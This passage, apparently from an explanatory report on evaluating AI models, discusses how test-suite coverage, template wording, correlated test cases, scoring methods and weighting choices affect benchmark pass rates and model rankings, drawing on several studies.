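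The reduction in size is more convincing than the improvement. The researchers tried ten thresholds for how much new coverage a case had to add, and the 13% improvement comes from choosing the best threshold for each test of the BERT model. Averaged over all ten thresholds, BERT's failure rate rose by only 1.55 points, and RoBERTa's fell by 1.85 points. On a test that changed people's names, BERT's failure rate was 5.14% on the full suite, 100% at the best threshold, and 16.86% on average across the thresholds.

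A smaller suite drawn from an existing one can't contain any failures that the original lacked, so a higher failure rate only means that failures make up a larger share of the remaining cases. Running the smaller suite saves time, but it doesn't test any new behaviors, and its failure rate doesn't describe the original set of sentences.

A larger and more recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on such measures. It examined several other kinds of neuron coverage in language models from BERT to LLaMA. The researchers made small changes to sentences that the models had classified correctly. Some changes caused errors and others did not. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer.

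The sentences that caused errors added only 0.32% more neuron coverage than the harmless ones. The difference should have been much larger if coverage reflected a suite's power to reveal errors. Most of the increase in coverage came from the sentences being new.

By the loosest coverage measure, a baseline set of 5,000 sentences that BERT had classified correctly activated 100% of its neurons. A suite could therefore reach full coverage without containing any failures, even though small misspellings could still make the model fail.

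Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. It rose as expected in 26 of 33 comparisons when inputs were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when they came from more categories. It also helped somewhat in searching for errors. In 10,000 attempts, random changes to sentences produced 1,589 errors, while a search guided by three coverage measures together produced 2,045. Searches guided by a single measure produced between 1,604 and 1,815.

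These measures may therefore help testers avoid repeating the same kind of sentence. They can't show which missing behaviors matter to users. Both studies also used models much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

Testers can also set some functionalities aside and check whether results on the rest predict results on those. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this in their experiments with BELUGA for models trained on a suite, and the models usually did worse on capabilities left out of their training. A microscopy study examined a related question with agents that had not trained on the tests.

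*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) describes AI agents that Johnson and Abshire built to operate X-ray microscopes made by Zeiss, their employer. Their 53 tests ranged from single actions, such as moving part of the instrument, to long procedures that ended with a safe shutdown. They recorded 1,949 runs by 105 versions of the system, which differed in the language model, the number of agents, the reference documents available and other settings.

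They then trained statistical models to predict from these settings whether a run would pass. They measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passed run gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the statistical model had to predict | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| New versions of the system on familiar tests | 0.78 |
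| Results on tests left out of its training | 0.55 |

The best model predicted results on familiar tests fairly well, mainly because it had learned which tests were hard. Almost every version passed the simple tests, and most failed the long procedures. Without that information, the model's predictions were barely better than guessing. A developer therefore couldn't use results on the 53 tests to tell which settings would work best for a new task.

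This doesn't show that an agent's passes fail to carry over to new tasks, because the study didn't compare each agent's pass rates on different sets of tests. The agents also did useful work in successful runs of five tasks outside the 53 tests, where they centered a sample, measured it, chose an exposure time, made a scan and counted the defects in the result. The data are also limited because the researchers changed the software during the study and didn't run every version on every test.

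In the additional tasks, the agent was least reliable at picking out defects in the images, a step that required it to write its own code. Only one of the 53 tests was devoted to image analysis, compared with 19 for single instrument actions, although some of the longer procedures also involved images.

Johnson and Abshire conclude that their benchmark is useful for confirming that an agent can do specified tasks, noticing when an update breaks something, diagnosing failures and comparing agents on the tests themselves. A test that every version passes still serves the first two purposes, though it can't help a developer choose between versions. To predict results on new tasks, they suggest describing each task by features such as the tools it requires, then using a statistical model to find similar tasks.

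### What benchmark authors should show

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began to test traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. They addressed it with the concept of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Part of construct validity is content validity, which requires a test to represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure.

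Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied this idea to 445 benchmarks for language models, with the help of 29 expert reviewers. They found weaknesses in almost all of them:

- **Definitions:** 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- **Choice of items:** 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.
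- **Statistics:** 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- **Validity:** 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The reviewers made many judgment calls, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The percentages are therefore approximate.

Convenient data can subtly distort a benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

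The review recommends that benchmark authors define what they are measuring, say what they have left out and test each component separately. They should sample items so that they represent the whole range of possible tasks, and control for other skills that could affect the result. CheckList's "negated neutral" test does not control for other skills when used on BERT, because a model can fail it without misunderstanding negation. Authors should also explain the limits of any reused data, check whether models have already seen the items, report uncertainty, analyze errors and justify the claim that the benchmark measures something important.

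### Evidence that a suite is representative

A suite can find faults without being representative. HateCheck and CheckList use deliberately simple sentences because a failure on an easy case is easier to interpret. But anyone who presents a pass rate as an estimate of how a model will perform in use is claiming that the suite represents that use.

To show that a suite tests the capabilities that matter, its developers would first have to say what the model will be used for, since a set of airline tweets can't represent hospital records. They would then need a random sample of real inputs from that use, sorted by behavior by people who didn't write the tests. The sample would show how common each behavior is and how many inputs fit none of the tested ones. For rare behaviors with serious consequences, the developers could collect extra cases and report them separately, so that these cases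 don't distort the estimate for ordinary use.

Even then, the test cases for a behavior might be easier than real examples of it. The most direct check is to make a prediction and see whether it comes true. Imagine that three behaviors account for 60%, 30% and 10% of a company's messages, and that a model's pass rates on them are 98%, 90% and 50%. The predicted success rate is

0.60 × 98% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.8%

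The company then has people label a fresh random sample of messages and compares the model's answers with their labels. If the model gets about 91% right, the suite predicted the model's performance well. If it gets 80% right, the test sentences are probably too easy or the messages involve behaviors that the suite doesn't test.

A single match could also come from errors that cancel out, if the suite is too hard on one behavior and too easy on another. The company should therefore compare the results for each behavior separately and repeat the check with several models, including some released after the suite was written. It would need to do this again whenever customers began using the model for something new.

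## How much a failure rate depends on the template

A test suite can cover the right behaviors and still give a misleading failure rate, because the rate also depends on which sentences the testers happened to write. This is easy to miss with templates, because one template can produce thousands of test cases that all share a sentence pattern, and that pattern may be unusually easy or hard for the model.

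### Rewording templates that measure bias

The problem became well known through work on social bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded 14 templates that other researchers had published. They changed verb tenses, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, changed punctuation and added phrases that didn't change the main content. A small group of NLP experts reviewed the new versions, and the team kept the 90 that a majority approved, without selecting any for their effect on the results.

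They tested RoBERTa on four tasks. For sentiment analysis, they used pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered phrase, such as "my son" and "my daughter", and checked whether the model scored one gender's sentences significantly more positively. Six of the seven original templates showed a bias toward men and one showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. Nine changed it from a bias toward men to no significant difference, three did the reverse, and one changed it from a bias toward men to a bias toward women.

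In 12 of the 13 cases where the verdict changed, a small shift moved the result across the threshold for significance. These 12 changes show that the verdicts were fragile, but not that the model behaved very differently.

The change in the inference task was larger. Its single template produces pairs such as "A doctor bought a car" and "A woman bought a car", and the model should always answer that the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second. With the original template, the share of correct answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words than for male ones. In the passive voice ("A car was bought by a doctor"), it was 17.5 points higher for female words. The original template has about two million cases, so a tester could measure this difference very precisely and still find the opposite one with the passive version.

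In the third task, RoBERTa filled in a missing word, and the researchers counted how many traits it associated more strongly with men than with women:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[Person] is [trait]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[Person] was [trait]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[Person] can be described as [trait]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

The last task was detecting toxic comments. The researchers measured how far each identity group's error rate was from the overall rate, and added up the gaps. After the templates were reworded, the total gap fell by 25% for false positives but rose by 127% for false negatives, from 1.22 to 2.77. However, these figures mostly reflect one of the five original templates, "[NAME] is a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY]", which supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 cases. If all five templates count equally, the total gap for false negatives rises by only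 41%, from 2.18 to 3.08.

Bias measures may be more sensitive to wording than pass rates are, because they compare two groups, and a modest change in either group's result can reverse the sign of a small difference. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning a little. For example, one version of "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]" said that the person was "dealing with" a situation of some kind.

### Pass rates for different phrasings

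MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) measured ordinary pass rates in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*. They trained two models, BioRedditBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to recognize social media posts that report a harmful side effect of a drug. Only BioRedditBERT had earlier learned from medical text, but the two did almost equally well on held-out posts, with F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms) of 0.698 and 0.700 respectively.

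The researchers then tested both models on 11,265 cases from 99 basic templates. Some cases checked whether the models understood the order of events, since a symptom that began before the patient took the drug can't be a side effect. When the symptom began after the patient took the drug, as in "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft," BioRedditBERT passed 48% of cases and XLM-RoBERTa 25%. On cases that tested the same skill with a time expression ("3 months ago I started being treated with zoloft, now I started encountering…"), they passed 90% and 80%.

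The high pass rates for time expressions also come from very few templates. The researchers filled each of these templates with every combination of 15 symptoms, five drug names and seven time expressions, which gives 525 cases per template. The 1,050 cases behind the 90% pass rate therefore came from two templates.

MacPhail and colleagues also plotted a pass rate for each template. The rates varied within every test except the one for beneficial effects, such as weight loss that the patient wanted. In that test, the models labeled 96% of cases as harmful side effects, so they passed nearly every case in the half where the effect was harmful and failed nearly every case in the other half. The passes may not show much understanding, because every template in the harmful half contained the word "problem", which could have given away the answer.

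The models in both studies are far weaker than those of 2026, so the reported percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But testers still generate many cases from a few templates, which creates the same statistical problem for any model.

### Why 500 cases can count as 20

Suppose a suite has 10 templates with 50 cases each. If a model always passes or fails all the cases from a template together, one case per template is as informative as all 50, so the 500 cases provide only 10 independent pieces of evidence.

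Real suites usually fall between this extreme and full independence. The correlation, r, between the results of two cases from the same template measures where a suite falls. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always match. For example, suppose a model fails 10% of all cases and r is 0.5. If one case fails, the chance that another case from the same template also fails is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 55%.

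If v is the variance of a single result, the average of m independent results has a variance of v/m. When the results are correlated, each one also varies together with the other m − 1, and the variance of the average becomes

(v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. They face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 10 templates of 50 cases with r = 0.5,

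design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5

500 / 25.5 = 19.6

The 500 cases therefore count as about 20 independent cases. If the model passes them all, the rough 95% upper bound on its failure rate (three divided by the number of independent cases) is 15%, not the 0.6% that 500 independent cases would give.

The same 500 cases are worth more if they come from more templates:

| Suite of 500 cases | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
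|---|---|---|---|
| 10 templates, 50 cases each | 85 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 templates, 10 cases each | 263 | 91 | 50 |
| 250 templates, 2 cases each | 455 | 333 | 250 |

With r = 0.5, 10 templates count as at most 20 independent cases, even with a million cases each, so longer word lists can't make up for having too few templates.

The adjusted bound is approximate because the design effect describes how much a measured pass rate would vary, while the chance of a run with no failures also depends on how the failures are distributed among templates.

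Testers also need a value for r, which they would normally estimate by comparing how much results vary between templates with how much they vary within them. If every case passes, there is no variation of either kind, and the data fit r = 0 and r = 1 equally well. Testers can borrow an estimate from a weaker model that failed some of the cases, but the stronger model's failures may follow a different pattern. The cautious choice is to assume that r = 1 and count templates instead of cases. Ten templates without a failure then give an exact upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

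### Failures that depend on one filled-in value

Cases can also fail together because they share a filled-in word or number. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 cases from each, essentially every combination their lists allowed. They had three small models answer every problem several times, and counted a failure if a model's most common answer was wrong or tied with another.

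In one template, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of golf balls that were blue was 2/7. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The template had 31 possible values for that fraction, so a tester who picked 10 at random would have had a 68% chance of leaving out 2/7 and missing most of the failures.

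The other two models had similar weaknesses. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the water part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't require. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came when the field size was 35. But failures were spread fairly evenly over the names of people, drinks and places, so a tester who adds more names to a word list may get many more cases but find few new faults.

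The failure rates also varied widely between templates. These are the researchers' estimates when each model answered eight times:

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and remoras | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Fog crossing a city | 0.04% | none found | none found |
| Dice | 9.11% | 4.87% | 0.47% |
| Students' hobbies | 1.80% | none found | none found |
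| Popcorn | 5.62% | 1.09% | 3.37% |
| Sugar and water | 0.07% | none found | none found |
| Fruit harvest | 0.35% | none found | 0.13% |
| Juggling | 0.15% | 0.14% | none found |
| Objects on a tray | none found | 0.35% | none found |
| **Mean of all nine** | 1.91% | 0.72% | 0.45% |
| **Mean without dice** | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.45% |

Much of this variation reflects difficulty rather than wording, because the templates pose different problems. Still, a perfect result on one template is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. In the table, the gpt-oss model had no failures in about 100,000 cases on each of four templates, yet it failed nearly 5% of the dice problems. Whether it ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depends on whether the suite includes the dice template.

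### Measuring rare failures with fewer cases

Rare failures are expensive to measure. If a model fails once in 100,000 cases, estimating that rate to within about 10% (one standard error) takes 10 million cases chosen at random. Kim and colleagues reduced the number by deliberately choosing cases that were likely to fail and then correcting for that choice, a technique called importance sampling. Their method has five steps:

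1. Give every value in each word list the same probability, draw a batch of cases and run the model on them.
2. Find the values that appear in the failed cases and raise their probabilities. The researchers moved only a tenth of the way toward the new probabilities each time, so that a few chance failures wouldn't dominate.
3. Draw a new batch with the updated probabilities and repeat, for 10 rounds in total.
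4. Mix the final probabilities with the original equal ones, so that every case still has some chance of being drawn.
5. Draw the final sample. Multiply each failure by the case's original probability divided by its new one, add up the results and divide by the number of cases drawn.

Suppose a blank has 20 equally likely values, and the model fails half the time with one of them and never with the others. Its true failure rate is 2.5%. A random sample of 100 cases would contain that value about five times and produce two or three failures. If the tester instead draws the value half the time, it appears about 50 times and produces about 25 failures. To correct for this, each failure counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, because the tester drew the value 10 times as often as random sampling would. The estimate is 25 × 0.1/100, which is again 2.5%, but random sampling would need 13 times as many cases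 to be as precise.

The reduction in test cases varied greatly by model and template. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit problem, with 16 answers per case, random sampling needed 156 times as many cases as the method to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. That factor fell to 83 when the original probabilities made up half of the final mixture. It was at most about 17 for every other combination of model and template, and on the popcorn problem the method gave almost no reduction for the same Gemini model. The researchers also chose the best batch sizes after seeing the results, so a tester who had to choose them in advance would probably get a smaller reduction.

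The method works best when a few values cause most of the failures. If the early rounds find no failures, the probabilities don't change and the tester is still sampling at random, so the method can't help when every test passes. Even a precise estimate of the failure rate applies only to the template in use.

### Evidence that wording matters less than it seems

In a recent check, rewording mostly did not change the original conclusion. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied models that assign probabilities to a set of labels instead of writing text. They asked the models to rate the average intelligence of people in different places and correlated the ratings with infant mortality, which they used as a sign of poor living conditions. A negative correlation means the model tended to give lower ratings to places with worse conditions.

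GPT-6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the researchers' main score because it gave nearly every place about the same rating. To see whether it would still look almost unbiased if the prompt changed, the researchers tested it and another model, Jev-1.14, on 500 places with four variations of the prompt. Two variations changed the wording and two changed the rating scale.

When Jev-1.14 was given place names, its correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 across all versions of the prompt. GPT-6 Luna's correlation was −0.62 with the original prompt and no stronger with any variation. When it was given coordinates instead, the correlation was −0.48 with the original prompt and −0.58 at its strongest. The published template had therefore not masked a much stronger bias.

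Exceptions appeared when the researchers reversed the scale so that 0 meant the highest intelligence. GPT-6 Luna's correlation for place names fell to −0.01, and its refusals for coordinates rose from 10% to 61%. The change may have made the task confusing. When Jev-1.14 had to estimate infant mortality itself on a reversed scale, its otherwise good answers correlated negatively with the true figures (−0.17 and −0.10). A correlation near zero on a reversed scale is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

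Some apparent effects of wording come from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates per benchmark. They scored the models first with common automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, and then by having another language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. With the second method, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 on a set of science questions. For four models on the same questions, the average correlation between their rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

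Scoring without a language model can also give stable rankings. For mathematics problems, the researchers' automatic method could recognize equivalent expressions, and the rankings already had a correlation of 0.96. Better scoring did not remove every difference, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers. For 73% of questions, a model's answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. Overall accuracy barely changed between templates because about as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. An average pass rate can therefore be stable even when many individual results change.

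Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores shift when testers reorder the grading criteria or label the scores differently. Giving the judge an example of a perfect answer helped. Hua and colleagues also gave their judges the correct answer, and the judges' verdicts closely matched those of the human graders.

Scoring can hide the effect of wording as well as exaggerate it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) scored four models both on the text they wrote and on which of the listed answers they gave the highest probability. The second method narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates. Under that method, the right answer only has to be slightly more probable than the others, so a model can pass even if a new wording makes it write something else. Users don't normally give a model a list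 of answers to choose from.

A model may also favor a particular answer word whatever the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested this by asking the same yes-or-no questions in opposite forms, so that a consistent model would have to switch its answer. Some models mostly answered "No" to both forms. If the test had used only the original wording, this habit would have looked like caution. The ranking of models on another measure, their sensitivity to evidence, stayed mostly the same when the questions were rephrased, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The correlation fell to 0.58 when the models had to choose between lettered options with "No" first.

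A template suite has the same weakness if every case for a behavior has the same correct answer. Testers can guard against it by writing matching cases with the opposite answer, as HateCheck does with hateful and harmless negations.

### Using more templates

The most direct remedy is to add templates. If pass rates for individual templates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of their average is about 6 points with 10 templates and about 3 with 40. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a survey of models' values in which capitalizing "God" sometimes changed the answers. The survey used 6 to 20 versions of each question, which gave more stable results.

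The new templates need to differ meaningfully. Several of the rewordings in the 2022 bias study only added an exclamation mark. Ten such versions may provide little more evidence than one, just as 50 cases from one template may provide little more than a single case.

Running the same prompt repeatedly does not show how much the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected important genes from a fixed dataset. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even when each gave nearly the same selection every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the instructions.

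*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested 21 models on classification tasks and found that the best templates for one model often weren't the best for another, even in the same family. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by finding one best template. The paper suggests averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised average accuracy and made it less dependent on the choice of templates. But that accuracy is for a system that runs each input through several templates, so a company that plans to use only one prompt still needs to know how that prompt performs.

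### Reporting results by template

Testers can make a table of pass rates by template from the results they already have. The table can distinguish two very different models with the same overall score. Suppose both pass 80% of 500 cases from 10 templates. The first passes about 80% of the cases from every template. The second passes every case from eight templates and none from the other two, which gives its developer a specific fault to look for.

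The two models' pass rates also differ in uncertainty. If the first model's results are independent, the standard error of its pass rate is about 1.8 percentage points. For the second, the tester should treat the 10 template results as the data. Their standard deviation is 42 points, and dividing by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of about 13. This standard error is clustered by template, so it accounts for the correlation. The tester can also estimate it by repeatedly drawing templates at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, recalculating the average each time and measuring how much it varies.

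In *AfriSyCo* (2026), the effect of assertive phrasing on models' answers was 42.5 percentage points with one family of prompts, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. When the researchers resampled both the questions and the prompt families, they got an average of 30.4 points and an interval from 20.7 to 42.0. They warn that three families are too few to support conclusions about other prompts. In a separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing reduced the rate at which the model Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%, a much larger difference than any between the three families.

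Clustered intervals fail when a model passes every test. Every template's pass rate is then 100%, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, which would suggest certainty. The tester should instead report the number of templates and a zero-failure bound calculated from that number.

### Reporting the worst template

Some testers also report the lowest pass rate of any template. This is useful if users are likely to write in the way the model handles worst, or if one bad pattern could cause serious harm. The second model above would score 0% on this measure, which shows its fault more clearly than 80% does.

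The lowest pass rate among templates usually falls as the tester adds templates, so a model tested with a more thorough suite tends to look worse. With few cases per template, the lowest rate may also be low by chance. A fair comparison between models needs the same templates and the same number of cases for each.

Reporting only the result on the worst template can also miss much of the problem. Sadrieh compared how much results varied between templates for whole datasets and for individual examples. On average, a fixed ranking of templates left 54% of the variation within examples unexplained, because the best wording often differed between examples. The figure ranged from 15% on one dataset to more than 70% on others. It comes from a word-overlap score, so some of it may reflect the scoring method, although the outputs Sadrieh checked by hand were in the right format.

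The pass rate on the worst template doesn't show how many questions the model answers correctly in every wording. As an extreme case, suppose a tester puts the same 10 questions into each of 10 templates, and the model gets one question wrong per template, a different one each time. Every template has a pass rate of 90%, so the worst is 90% and the spread is zero. Yet the model answers no question correctly in all 10 wordings. To detect this, the tester has to use the same questions in every template and also report the share that pass in all of them.

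## Whether the weights decide which model wins

Even if every pass rate is reliable, the winning model can depend on how a tester combines them. Even a plain average requires a choice of weights, because the tester must decide whether to count each test case, each functionality or each category equally.

### Three averages of the same translations

In 2020, Avramidis and colleagues reported three averages for German-to-English translation systems, and the choice of average greatly changes how much one category counts. Verb tense, aspect and mood, one of the suite's 14 categories, contains 4,447 of the 5,514 sentences and 59 of the 107 phenomena. It therefore makes up 81% of the micro-average, 55% of the phenomenon average and 7% of the category average.

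These are the results and ranks for four of the 11 systems:

| System | Micro-average | Average by phenomenon | Average by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huoshan | 85.4% (1st) | 88.0% (2nd) | 86.8% (2nd) |
| Tohoku | 85.3% (2nd) | 89.1% (1st) | 88.1% (1st) |
| OPPO | 79.1% (5th) | 83.7% (7th) | 80.0% (8th) |
| Online-B | 77.7% (7th) | 85.1% (5th) | 84.6% (4th) |

OPPO falls behind Online-B largely because it could hardly translate questions. It failed 69 of the 74 items on yes-or-no questions, questions with words such as "who", and question tags such as "isn't it?" Those 69 failures lowered its micro-average by 1.3 points, its phenomenon average by 2.6 and its category average by 3.9.

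How much failures on questions should lower a system's score depends on what the system will translate. OPPO had the third-highest BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, on the competition's news articles. News articles probably contain few questions, but a company that translates customers' emails would notice these failures immediately.

The top of the table is more stable, with Tohoku and Huoshan in the first two places on all three averages. The year before, the choice of average changed the winner. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2019) reports that RWTH Aachen's system led Facebook's by 83.6% to 80.9% when scores were averaged over sentences, but Facebook's led by 87.5% to 82.8% when they were averaged over categories. Microsoft's MSRA system was last of 16 on the sentence average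 and ninth on the category average, because its main weakness was verbs.

Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues, who built the suite, warn against relying on any of these averages. They wrote the sentences to expose errors, so the mix doesn't reflect how often each phenomenon occurs in real text. In *Fine-grained evaluation of German-English Machine Translation based on a Test Suite* (2018), they noted that the distribution "does not represent an objective notion of quality." They tested differences between systems for statistical significance but left out the category averages, which they considered less meaningful because one category dominated.

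### The ACES results with equal weights

Deliberately chosen weights, such as the ACES-Score's 5, 1 and 0.1, can also decide the order. Among the 33 translation metrics that Amrhein and colleagues compared in 2023, CometKiwi had the highest score and BLEURT-20 was 15th. Their category results add up as follows:

| | CometKiwi | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five categories with a weight of 5 | 3.438 | 1.890 |
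| Sum of the four categories with a weight of 1 | 0.685 | 2.527 |
| Punctuation | 0.765 | 0.708 |

With the published weights, the scores are

CometKiwi = 5 × 3.438 + 0.685 + 0.1 × 0.765 = 17.95

BLEURT-20 = 5 × 1.890 + 2.527 + 0.1 × 0.708 = 12.05

If all ten categories count equally, the order reverses:

CometKiwi = 3.438 + 0.685 + 0.765 = 4.89

BLEURT-20 = 1.890 + 2.527 + 0.708 = 5.13

BLEURT-20 rises to second place, behind XCOMET-Ensemble with 5.21, and CometKiwi drops to fourth.

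Equal weights are an extreme choice here, since they make a misplaced comma as important as a missing sentence. To find where the order changes, replace the weight of 5 with w and keep the other weights. The two scores are equal when

3.438w + 0.685 + 0.077 = 1.890w + 2.527 + 0.071

which gives w ≈ 1.2. Anyone who thinks the five major kinds of error are at least 1.2 times as serious as the four minor ones would still put CometKiwi ahead of BLEURT-20.

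The order depends more on which errors count as major. A company that publishes translations without an editor might move untranslated text and text in the wrong language into the major group. If both categories get a weight of 5, BLEURT-20 leads 17.16 to 16.30.

### A pass threshold is a hidden weight

Many benchmarks for AI agents score each task and count the tasks that reach a cutoff. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. A judge model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the task's score is a weighted average of the part scores. A task passes if its score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

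Under this rule, improving from 20% to 80% on a task adds nothing to the pass rate, even if the partial work is useful, while improving from 84% to 85% adds a full pass.

The researchers recalculated the results with other cutoffs for 19 combinations of model and agent software. The table includes two of those combinations:

| Cutoff | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs that pass | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
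| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 62.34% | 46.75% | 29.87% | 14.29% | 5.19% |
| GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | 51.95% | 44.16% | 32.47% | 20.78% | 10.39% |
| Rank correlation with the 85% results | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

GPT-6 Luna leads at the two lower cutoffs and GPT-6 Sol at the three higher ones. In Qwen Code, GPT-6 Sol ranks 17th by average score but eighth by pass rate at 85%, so it finishes some tasks very well and does badly on many others. A user who can complete a nearly finished job might prefer Luna. At the 85% cutoff, Luna and Sol differ by only two tasks, which could be due to chance.

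The full ranking changes much less than the pass rates do. Moving the cutoff never takes first place away from Anthropic's models: either Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 always leads, though GPT-6 Astra ties with both at 90%. The correlations fall noticeably only at the 95% cutoff, where so few runs pass that one or two tasks can move a model several places. At the usual cutoff, removing the minimum of 3 for each part would let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass.

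The strictest threshold requires a program to pass every test. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs and ran two sets of tests on each, one for correct behavior and one for security. In Python, GPT-5 passed about 73% of the tests of each kind, but only 14.8% of its programs passed them all. In C++, Claude Opus 4.7 passed more tests of both kinds than GPT-4.1, yet fewer of its programs passed everything (5.0% against 5.9%, a difference of only about three programs out of 307). The strict rule makes sense for security because an attacker needs only one vulnerability, but it discards most of the information about how close each program came to passing.

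### Four bases for choosing weights

The right weights depend on what a wrong answer costs and who bears that cost. Suppose a bank is choosing among four chatbots and has tested three functionalities. All the numbers are invented:

| | Share of messages | Severity weight | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance questions | 90% | 1 | 99% | 90% | 75% | 85% |
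| Card disputes | 9% | 4 | 70% | 98% | 65% | 85% |
| Fraud reports | 1% | 15 | 60% | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| Equal weights | | | 76.3% | **86.7%** | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Weighted by frequency | | | **96.0%** | 90.5% | 74.3% | 85.0% |
| Weighted by severity | | | 64.0% | 78.1% | **90.3%** | 85.0% |
| Lowest pass rate | | | 60% | 72% | 65% | **85%** |

Equal weights select model B, frequency selects A, severity selects C, and a required minimum of 80% on every functionality leaves only D.

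Equal weights are easy to explain and require no data about use, but the resulting score depends on how the tester divides the functionalities. If the bank split fraud reports into stolen cards, fake websites and suspicious transfers, and each model kept the same pass rate on all three, fraud would make up three fifths of the average and Model C would win.

Weighting by frequency estimates the share of messages a model will handle correctly, provided the test cases resemble real messages. This suits a product in which all mistakes are about equally serious. It can also separate models that tie on a general benchmark. In EverydayBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both pass 49.35% of tasks. Sol passes more of the analysis tasks (54.55% to 36.36%), while Astra passes more of the tasks that ask for a finished product such as a tool or report (76.92% to 46.15%). The better choice for a company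 depends on its mix of work, although these groups have only 11 and 13 tasks respectively.

Severity weights keep rare but dangerous failures from disappearing in the average. They are hard to set, and CheckList's 1-to-5 bug ratings don't work as weights, because a bug rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one rated 2. In medicine, testers sometimes give every level of urgency the same weight so that common cases don't dominate. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognize how urgent a patient's case is. When it weighted the urgency levels equally, every model's accuracy fell and some models changed rank by up to three places.

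Severity weights don't account for how often each failure happens. To estimate the expected harm, the bank can multiply each functionality's share of messages by its failure rate and by the harm of one failure, then add the results. If the severity weights are used as the measure of harm, model B does the least harm, and it remains the best choice until a missed fraud report is about 71 times as harmful as a wrong answer about a balance. Model D is best between 71 and 125 times, and model C is best above that. The bank therefore needs only enough evidence to tell which range the ratio is in.

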